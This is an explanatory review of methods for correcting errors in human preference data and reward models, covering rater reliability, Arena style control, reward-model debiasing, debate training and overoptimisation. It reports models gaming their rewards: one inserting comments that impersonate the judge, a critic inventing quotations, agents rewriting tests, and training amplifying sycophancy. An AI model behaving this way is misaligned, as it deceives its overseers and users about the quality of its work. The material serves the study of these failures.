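The same study tested whether gold questions work better when disguised, using 90 paid participants recruited through Prolific. Some gold questions looked like ordinary comparisons. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. People who got every gold question right and people who missed at least one differed more in their accuracy on the rest of the work when the gold questions were disguised. The size of this effect is uncertain with only 90 participants, but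 a rater who skims everything else would plausibly still notice an instruction.

Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, partly because raters can learn to recognise a small set. A larger set also gives a more precise estimate of a rater's accuracy. For a rater who is right 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 20 questions and about 8 with 100.

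The weight formula is unreliable for raters with short records. A rater who gets five out of five has an apparent reliability of 100% and so an infinite weight, which overrules everyone else. A simple remedy is to start each rater with some imaginary answers at the average rate, for example seven right out of ten. Five out of five then becomes 12 out of 15, or 80%, which gives a weight of 1.39.

Gold questions are harder to use on public platforms, where visitors write their own prompts and expect useful answers. The platform would have to interrupt them with someone else's question or secretly give them a bad answer.

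### Asking the same question twice

A rater's own earlier votes can also serve as a check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose showing some pairs twice and counting how often the rater repeats their choice. If c is the share of votes that a rater casts with care, and δ is the chance that a careful rater ends up guessing the second time, then:

chance of repeating a choice = ½ + c × (1 − δ) / 2

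The check doesn't penalise unusual taste, because it doesn't compare the rater with anyone else. It also saves experts' time. On three of the four datasets the researchers examined, even an ideal expert check would require inspecting 100 to 500 of a rater's votes to judge with reasonable confidence how careful the rater is, because most pairs were closely matched and careful people often disagree on such pairs.

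The researchers expect δ to be small, but the ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice only 68% of the time. If all of them were careful, δ was 0.64. With δ that high, a rater who clicks at random a fifth of the time would repeat 64% of their choices, and a developer would need more than a thousand repeated pairs to reliably distinguish that from 68%. Repeating only pairs where the rater expressed a strong preference should help, since the ten participants were more consistent on those pairs.

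Consistency does not show that a rater is right. Someone who always picks the longer answer would pass perfectly.

### What reliability weights add in training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, built the Dawid–Skene steps into DPO and two related training methods. They first estimated each rater's reliability and the most probable verdict on each pair, and discarded pairs where that verdict was a tie. They then gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. This weighting was mild, since an evenly split pair still counted 57% as much as a unanimous one.

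The experiments used MultiPref, a set of 10,461 pairs judged by 227 people, and part of HelpSteer2. The table shows how often models trained with DPO won against an older version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, which uses questions from Arena users and an AI judge.

| Model and data | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | With reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
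| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Across both models, both datasets, three training methods and three measures, 32 of 36 scores rose, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that had done very badly on HelpSteer2. But in the third row, training on the weighted votes still left the model slightly worse than if the developer had not used the votes.

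Knowing each rater's reliability may not explain the whole gain. The method also labeled 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging, so it trained on fewer doubtful pairs. When Huang and colleagues just removed the pairs that raters had marked as low-confidence, Llama's score rose from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the full gain. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone listed first as a single rater, everyone listed second as another, and so on.

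Using a single η for each person is also a simplification, because a rater's reliability can change when they tire or hurry. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a rater's state during a session could systematically distort their votes. A developer with enough data could estimate reliability separately for each topic and for the start and end of a shift.

### Paying for careful and truthful votes

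Estimating reliability helps with ratings already collected, and payment can improve future ones. The simplest scheme pays raters a bonus on top of their base wage if they pass a check, such as a set of gold questions (questions with known answers).

Raters adjust their effort in response to such a scheme. If a bonus requires 80% on the gold questions and the test is precise, a rater has little reason to aim much higher. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the developer's shortfall compared with the ideal case, in which it could see every rater's effort directly. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus and to 1/n with pay that rises steadily with the measured score, where n is the number of checks. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the shortfall to about 42% of its original size under the bonus and to 25% under steadily rising pay. The calculation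 assumes that raters weigh money against effort precisely, so the advantage of rising pay may be smaller in practice.

Some schemes need no known answers. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base each person's payment on how their vote fits other people's votes. They assume that if most people prefer A to B and B to C, at least as large a majority prefers A to C. Under this assumption, people earn the most by telling the truth if everyone else does too, and they would not earn more by all switching to the same other strategy. Each person needs to judge only one pair, which would suit a crowd of occasional voters.

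"Truth" here means the rater's honest opinion, so a visitor who sincerely believes ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril earns the most by saying so. The guarantee also doesn't cover groups who coordinate in more complicated ways. Paying anonymous visitors would also give fraudsters a new reason to come.

### When disagreement looks like error

All the methods that learn reliability from agreement assume that one answer in each pair is better. This is a serious weakness because a minority with different tastes then looks like a group of bad raters.

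Suppose 100 people judge many pairs of replies that differ only in whether they contain emojis. Seventy prefer emojis, thirty prefer plain text, and each follows their taste 80% of the time. Majority voting marks the emoji version as correct. The thirty agree with that label only 20% of the time, so they get a weight of −1.39, and the method counts their votes for plain text as votes for emojis. Setting negative weights to zero would stop the reversal but still exclude these thirty people's votes.

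Some methods measure predictability instead of accuracy. In *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016) rate a person as less trustworthy when their labels are harder to predict from everyone else's. This worked on mammograms, where a biopsy shows who was right. On questions of taste, the method would rate someone whose preferences are unrelated to the majority's as poorly as someone who clicks at random.

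A developer can combine checks to tell dissent from error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes testing whether people give the same answer at different times, with different wording, and with the options reordered. It treats inconsistent answers as a fault in the measurement, and consistent answers that differ from other people's as real preferences. Factual gold questions then help separate people with unusual tastes from people who lack knowledge.

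| Rater | Repeats their own choices | Factual gold questions | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Often doesn't | About half right | Weight near zero |
| Careful but uninformed | Usually | Passes easy ones, misses those needing expertise | Less weight on that subject only |
| Careful, with minority tastes | Usually | Passes | Full weight on questions of taste |
| Deliberately misleading | Usually | Mostly wrong, unless they recognise the questions | Exclude |

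If it is unclear whether a rating reflects a mistake or a difference in taste, the developer can show the rater the relevant fact and ask again. A rater who changes their vote after reading the leaflet on lisinopril made a mistake the first time, while one who still prefers the blunter of two accurate answers has a different taste.

Reliability weights should probably be used only for questions with right answers, and estimated only from those questions. On matters of taste, removing careless raters is enough. Training already exaggerates the majority's preference, and giving dissenters less weight would exaggerate it further. It would also hide the disagreement from the developer, who might otherwise have offered users a setting, such as one for emojis.

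### Visitors who cast only a few votes

Weighting raters by reliability requires a record of their past ratings, and most visitors to public platforms have rated very little. Testing each rater with three gold questions would take more votes than the average user cast in Arena's early data, and a rater who clicked at random would still answer all three correctly one time in eight.

Estimating raters' reliability from only a few votes each can make results worse. In simulations by Shejole and colleagues, ordinary Bradley–Terry beat the methods that estimate reliability when votes were scarce and no rater was adversarial. One simulation had 2,000 votes from 500 raters, or four each. Those methods must estimate an η for each rater, and an estimate based on four votes is mostly noise. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in MultiPref, where most of the raters with the lowest scores had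 simply judged very few pairs.

Bayesian methods, such as the one in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), can reduce the damage by starting from a prior estimate of each rater's quality, much like the imaginary answers above. If that estimate is equivalent to seven right answers out of ten, a visitor who then gets three out of three right moves only from 70% to 77%. A developer can also estimate one reliability for a whole group, such as logged-in users voting on code, and apply it to newcomers in that group. The developer learns little about any individual this way, but can learn which groups' votes deserve more weight on which subjects.

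Individual weights are more useful for paid annotators, long-standing product accounts and the few visitors who vote often. Even in these groups, they shift influence towards heavy users, who may want different things from everyone else. An attacker can also answer honestly for months to earn a high weight, then use it to cast a few false votes about one drug.

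## Correcting errors that most raters share

Filters and reliability weights can't correct an error that most raters share, such as a liking for length, formatting, confidence or flattery. To correct such an error, a developer needs information from outside the votes. If the developer already knows what the error is, it can estimate how strongly the error affects votes and subtract the effect. Otherwise it needs judgements from people who know more than the original raters, or a program that can check the answers.

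### Arena's style control

In August 2024 the researchers who ran Chatbot Arena tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above Claude models that many users thought were better. Their post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) (LMSYS was their research group), introduced "style control", which adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ + γ × z)

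Here z measures how much longer model i's answer is, and γ measures how strongly voters reward length. The full version has four such terms, for length, headers, bold text and lists. Before rescaling, the length term is:

z = (lengthᵢ − lengthⱼ) / (lengthᵢ + lengthⱼ)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A 20-token difference gives 0.33 when the answers are 40 and 20 tokens long, but only 0.02 when they are 520 and 500.

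Fitting the formula estimates the scores and the style effects together, which is possible because each model writes some long answers and some short ones. If models win more often when their answers are longer, the fit attributes the extra wins to length. The leaderboard then ranks models by the scores s alone.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of length on the rescaled measure raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%, while one unit of lists raises it to less than 51%. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer. Omitting a feature from a correction can therefore cause its effect to be attributed to a related one.

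| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Anthropic's models rose and xAI's fell, as Goedecke said in summing up the change. Goedecke also said that OpenAI's models fell, but among the top 20 models, five of OpenAI's rose and only one of them, GPT-4o-mini, fell.

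Users of a second platform also preferred longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built on comparisons inside the company's chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Correcting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Scale also corrects for loading time, because users tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought.

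In April 2025 Arena extended the correction to tone and emojis. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to sort the chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the correction for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. The number of emojis had almost no effect of its own (−0.004), so the emojis that Arena's critics complain about may have mattered less than the length and cheerfulness of the replies that contained them.

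The size of these effects depends on the task. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found them fairly stable over time in ordinary chat up to July 2025. A month later, Arena returned to the uncorrected formula on its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. In late October 2026, the tracking site LLM Reference listed style control as the default view for the main text leaderboard.

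### What the correction misses and what it wrongly removes

Style control doesn't correct for factual errors. If two answers about ibuprofen have the same length, layout and tone but one is false, it doesn't change the votes between them, no matter how many voters believed the false one. It also can't correct for aspects of style that nobody has measured, such as how authoritative an answer sounds.

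Even for length, the correction removes only the average effect. In the earlier audit example, a longer, wrong answer gets 64% of the votes. If it is one unit longer, subtracting the average effect raises the right answer's share from 36% to only 42%. The wrong answer still wins because the voters who could not check the fact relied on length far more than the average voter did.

On other questions, style control overcorrects. An answer that explains the risk to the kidneys is longer than one that says only "avoid it", and many voters may prefer it for the explanation. Style control attributes part of that preference to length. LMSYS acknowledged that working through a reasoning question step by step can make an answer both longer and better.

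Expert judgements can help separate useful length from padding. Suppose the length coefficient is 0.25 in visitors' votes and 0.10 when experts judge the same pairs. The experts' figure is a reasonable estimate of how much length helps, so the developer should subtract only the remaining 0.15.

Finally, style control corrects the leaderboard's ranking but doesn't change the votes, so a developer who trains a model on those votes still gets the raters' full preference for length.

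### Removing bias from a reward model

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, a 2024 method that splits the reward into one part for quality and another for length, then discards the length part before training the language model.

A reward model can pick up a strong bias from a small share of its training data. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, started with 71,600 pairs and planted false preferences. In 1.4% of the final set, an answer laid out as a list was preferred to the same answer without the list, and in another 0.7%, an answer with bold text was preferred to the same answer without it. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred the list 92.5% of the time and bold text 89.0% of the time.

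Their remedy adds a small second network that takes the reward model's internal representation of two answers and predicts which one has the list. Training penalises the reward model when the prediction is correct, so the reward model learns to score answers without encoding that information. Its preference for lists fell to 52.0% and for bold text to 51.2%, close to the ideal of 50%.

The effect of length was harder to remove. In a separate experiment on an existing preference dataset, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. The right correlation is unknown, since some longer answers deserve their higher scores.

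To simulate flattery, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some training answers, more often to preferred answers than to rejected ones. They tested their reward model on pairs where the worse answer began with the phrase. In a typical setting, its accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 82.6% for an ordinary reward model. But a fixed phrase is much easier to recognise than real flattery, such as praise for a bad business plan.

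A developer can also correct shared errors by changing the training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite losing answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more list-like. They added these rewrites to the training data as losing answers, so that the reward model would learn that such features don't make an answer better. On average, the reward model's rate of disagreement with people's majority choice fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

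Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did, and the extra training made them favour the features too little. Disagreement was measured against the majority view of three paid participants, who may share errors. That majority picked the flattering answer about half the time, so a model that agrees with it more often is not necessarily right more often. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how each existing pair of answers affects a bias, then reweights the pairs and retrains, without writing new answers.

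Some efforts to remove a preference for length have created the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a right answer of about 170 words and a padded right answer of about 480. An older model gave the padded version higher scores. The developers of several newer models had curated the data to prevent this, but those models penalised the padded version so heavily that they more often scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

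The researchers' own correction needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before scoring it. They averaged these lists over padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents padding. Removing it from each new answer gives:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The correction narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It also reduced the bias toward confident wording. Before the correction, opening a right answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

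The same method did not correct the bias toward agreeing with the user. On questions they otherwise got right, the five reward models preferred a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when the user suggested it. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to favor agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. This would be expected if agreement is often a sign of a good answer and a reward model can't identify the exceptions without factual knowledge.

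### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward model and a penalty for every token it wrote. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Models trained without the penalty showed neither change.

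A likely reason is that caution makes answers longer. Under a length penalty, "check with a pharmacist" is one of the easiest things to cut from the answer about ibuprofen, and reward models often give hedged answers lower scores anyway. A length penalty might also encourage flattery, which can be short. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

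Multiple-choice scores also held steady, so a developer relying on them would have missed the loss of accuracy. A benchmark of existing answers has a similar weakness, because training makes the model write new kinds of answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test confined to a fixed set of answers can always show whether a bias has disappeared or moved. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none reported enough evidence to tell which had happened.

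They also retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models penalised length after the adjustment, and in three of them this penalty was stronger than the original preference for or against length. The pooled figure was misleading because training mostly depends on how answers to the same prompt compare.

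A developer should therefore use the corrected reward to train a model, or at least to choose among many sampled answers, and then measure the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, with at least two starting models.

### Asking raters after they see the consequences

Subtracting a bias doesn't show which answer was true, but a rater can sometimes find out by waiting. For example, someone who rates a laptop recommendation a week after buying the laptop can judge it by how well the laptop works, whereas someone who rates it immediately has only the recommendation to go on.

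In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton University turned this into a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They argued that people rate advice by predicting how it will turn out, and that a chatbot can raise its ratings by making those predictions more optimistic. In their method, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. They tested it on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Models trained this way served users better than models trained on immediate ratings, both in simulations and when people evaluated them. The training feedback was simulated, so the study does not show how well the method works with real customers' ratings.

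Simulating the outcome avoids waiting for the real one, but the simulation has to be accurate. If the model that writes it also leaves out the interaction between ibuprofen and lisinopril, the evaluator will see a patient whose back feels better and approve the false answer.

Ratings given after people see the outcome can also be misleading. Suppose the combination causes noticeable harm to one in 100 people who follow the advice. A month later, the other 99 will report that it worked, so the false answer will be rated as highly as it was at first. Delayed ratings suit advice whose failures are common and easy to notice, such as a repair that doesn't hold or a booking for a restaurant that has closed, but catching rare harms requires someone who already knows the risk.

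### Critiques and debate

A critique can give raters a fact they lack before they vote. If the woman with the sore back read in a critique that the second answer contradicts her medicine's leaflet, she could check the leaflet and vote accordingly. But a persuasive but wrong critique could mislead her just as easily.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on debate with human judges and reports mixed results. Experiments in 2022 found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Later work found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Another study found benefits when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A voter facing a question about drugs is in the same position as that judge.

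Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied debate as a training method, with AI models in every role. They chose competition-style mathematics problems because the final answers could be checked, but kept the correct answers out of training. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, called Alice, wrote a solution. Another copy, Bob, criticised it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether Alice was right. Alice's reward was the share of judgements that Alice was right, and Bob's was the remaining share, apart from penalties for breaking format or length rules.

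| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| AI judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critique closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the automatic check. Later in training without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained them. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall.

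In early trials of the method, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and misrepresented Alice's work. Letting Alice reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

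In one of their side experiments, the model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as Arena's visitors do, than when it saw one at a time. The judge was again an AI, and the task was mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite error. The researchers warn that debate may help less on questions without a provable answer.

### Experts who check

Experts can check responses in place of voters. Surge AI says the experts on its Antidote leaderboard open every citation, run all the code and can spend hours on a single response. In one of its examples, an answer about "repairing" dopamine receptors cited real medical papers, but the experts who opened them found they were unrelated to the claims. A style correction would not have caught this, and visitors who reward citations without reading them would probably have voted for the answer.

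Surge gives no price for this work. At the $60 to $200 an hour that Sacra reported for specialists, spending an hour on each of two answers would cost $120 to $400 per comparison. Arena requires 1,000 comparisons before it lists a model, which would cost $120,000 to $400,000 at those rates. Votes from visitors cost almost nothing.

Antidote's coverage is also narrower. At launch it ranked models only on everyday use, with medicine, law and engineering to follow. Surge, which sells expert ratings, chose the examples in which Arena's voters fail and Surge's experts succeed. These examples show that careful checking can catch serious errors, but not how often it does.

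A developer can spend less on experts by hiring them only for the subjects where an audit finds that voters do worst. The experts' judgements then replace the votes in those subjects.

### Automatic checks

When a program can verify an answer, raters don't need to vote on whether it is correct. Developers already train models on mathematics problems with known solutions and on code that has to pass tests. An answer can't pass these checks by being flattering or long.

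These checks cover very little, however. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that rewarding only the final answer ignores how the model got there. A model can guess correctly and invent the reasoning, and a coding agent with access to the tests may rewrite them. A check against a drug database could confirm that an answer mentions the interaction with lisinopril, but not that a worried patient would understand the warning. Users' votes on the answers that pass can supply that judgement.

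| Shared error | Most suitable remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring lists, bold text or a cheerful tone | Style control for rankings; a corrected reward model for training | Another style takes its place |
| Favouring length | Subtract only the part of the preference that experts don't share | Losing useful explanations and warnings |
| Favouring confidence | Compare stated confidence with accuracy on questions with known answers | Rewarding hedges on everything |
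| Favouring flattery or agreement | Judgements from an independent expert, or from the user after the outcome | Penalising agreement when the user is right |
| Missing a wrong calculation or broken code | Automatic checks | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
| Missing a false claim that takes expertise to spot | Experts, or critiques that a rater can verify | High cost, or a persuasive false critique |
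| Approving advice that soon fails | Ratings after the outcome | Missing rare or delayed harm |

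## Limiting the optimisation and testing the model

Some errors remain after any cleaning and correction, and they do more harm the more strongly the developer optimises the language model against the reward model. Light optimisation makes higher-scoring answers slightly more common, and most of those scores are accurate. As optimisation increases, the model shifts towards the highest-scoring answers, which tend to be ones that the reward model overrates.

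### Picking the best of 16 answers

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winner's average score is:

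1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50

Quality and error vary equally, so each supplies half of that, 1.25 points. A developer who sees only the score would think the improvement twice as large as it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors of this kind:

gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

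If rating errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, selecting the highest-rated answer still improves quality, and selecting from more answers improves it further. The errors make selection less efficient. When their standard deviation is twice that of quality, only a fifth of the gain in rating reflects better quality. In the original example, the highest-rated of 1,000 answers is 2.29 points better than average.

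### How quality can fall while the score rises

Quality can fall if a few errors are very large. Suppose the reward model also gives one answer in 1,000 an undeserved bonus of 10 points, perhaps because it overrates a phrase.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 0.97 |

With 16 answers, the bonus rarely appears. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer has it, and such an answer is almost always selected, whatever its quality. Between the last two rows, the score doubles while quality drops by more than a third.

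Quality can also fall without any extreme errors, if the worst answers tend to be the most overrated. For instance, false answers about medicines may also be the most reassuring. Suppose the rating errors are twice as spread out as quality and have a correlation of −0.6 with it. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers then raises the score by 2.85 and lowers quality by 0.22. Even the mildest selection does harm in this case, so limiting the optimisation is not enough and the developer has to correct the reward.

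### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

To see when optimisation stops improving answers and starts making them worse, a researcher needs to know the true quality of every answer. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" standard in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained other reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimised a language model against each one. As optimisation continued, the trained reward model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

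They described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The number a reflects how fast quality rises at first, and b reflects how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, best-of-n improves quality most at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the gain is zero. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more data generally helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

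Overoptimisation also affects DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

These curves probably understate the danger of training on public votes. In the OpenAI experiment, the labels were right by definition because the gold model's scores defined quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out mistakes by human labellers. If most visitors prefer a false answer, even a perfect model of their votes will reward it, so accuracy may peak before approval does, or never rise.

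### When a KL penalty fails

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that it can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

Imagine a strange string of text that the reward model scores at 1,000 points, and that the starting model writes once in a billion answers. If training makes the model write it 1% of the time, the average reward rises by about 10. The KL divergence is only:

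0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.15

With β at 0.1, the model gains 10 points of reward and loses only 0.015 to the penalty. The other 99% of answers are unchanged, so its reward rises without the model getting any better. Raising β does not solve this when the errors are heavy-tailed, because there is always a rarer string with a higher score. Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the penalty improves quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

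The researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best example they found in 1% of answers would have required a large KL divergence, about 13, to gain less than 0.03 points of reward. These results are reassuring about the two models, but both are now old and small. The researchers also doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

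Capping the reward removes the danger from extreme scores. With a cap of 5 points, the strange string adds at most 0.05 to the average. But a cap doesn't help when an appealing false answer scores 1.5 and the true one scores 1.

### How harder training can reverse the effect on sycophancy

Moderate reward errors also become dangerous under stronger optimisation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, an Apple study by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), proves that the loss from using an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β. The loss grows this way because the training objective is highest when each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.4 in an answer's favour multiplies its odds by 55. Halving β to 0.05 raises this factor to about 3,000.

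*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that agreement with a mistaken user initially becomes more common in training if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less common if their average is lower. This can reverse later, because the highest-scoring answers count for more and more. Suppose a user believes that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, and the starting model agrees with her 20% of the time. Every answer that corrects her scores 1. Of the answers that agree, 90% score 0 and the most charming 10% score 1.5. The agreeing answers average only 0.15, so the reward model seems to favour correcting her.

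| β | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 79% |

A developer who tested the model at β = 0.5 would find that training had halved sycophancy, and might take that as a reason to train harder.

Developers can check whether a reward model favours agreement before any training. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's false belief to each prompt, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, choosing the highest-scoring of n answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest. However, the agreeing answers came from models instructed to agree, so they may differ from the ones a model would write unprompted.

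The researchers also derive a remedy, a penalty for answers that agree with a false belief. In the example with β at 0.1, a penalty of 0.27 would hold agreement at 20%. They prove that the penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it. It also requires knowing which beliefs are false, and the voters did not know this for a question about drug interactions.

They conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception. Public platforms and chat products both work this way. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreeable answers in 12,759 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of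 the time; otherwise the two were equally agreeable. This preference was weak, and part of it came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset that paid more attention to differences in values, it was −2 points. The datasets differ in too many ways for this to confirm the conjecture, but it is a good reason to check votes on such prompts separately.

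### Choosing the weight on user signals

In a weighted sum of rewards, a false answer can score higher than a true one if it pleases users enough, and the earlier flattery example showed that a small increase in the weight on user signals can be enough to cause this. The right weight depends on how much true and false answers differ on each reward, so no formula can give it in advance. Han and colleagues found their limit by training Meta's chatbot at several weights on hearts, and a developer can do the same. The developer should start at a weight of zero, raise it in small steps, and keep the largest weight at which a trusted measure, such as expert-judged accuracy, does not fall. Looking at samples is not enough, because Han and colleagues saw no visible reward hacking at a weight of 0.1 even though needless goodbyes had nearly tripled.

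One suggestion is to replace the sum of scores with a condition, so that hearts count only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. For factual questions, a condition based on accuracy would be better. Han and colleagues noticed that their hearts model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so on those questions even a small weight on hearts adds mostly noise or bias.

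### Deciding when to stop

A KL limit stops training once the model has moved a set distance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how that distance should depend on the number of votes. They found that the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly like this:

gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K)

The KL limit, K, should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. A lower limit wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. Extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 doubles the useful KL limit but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

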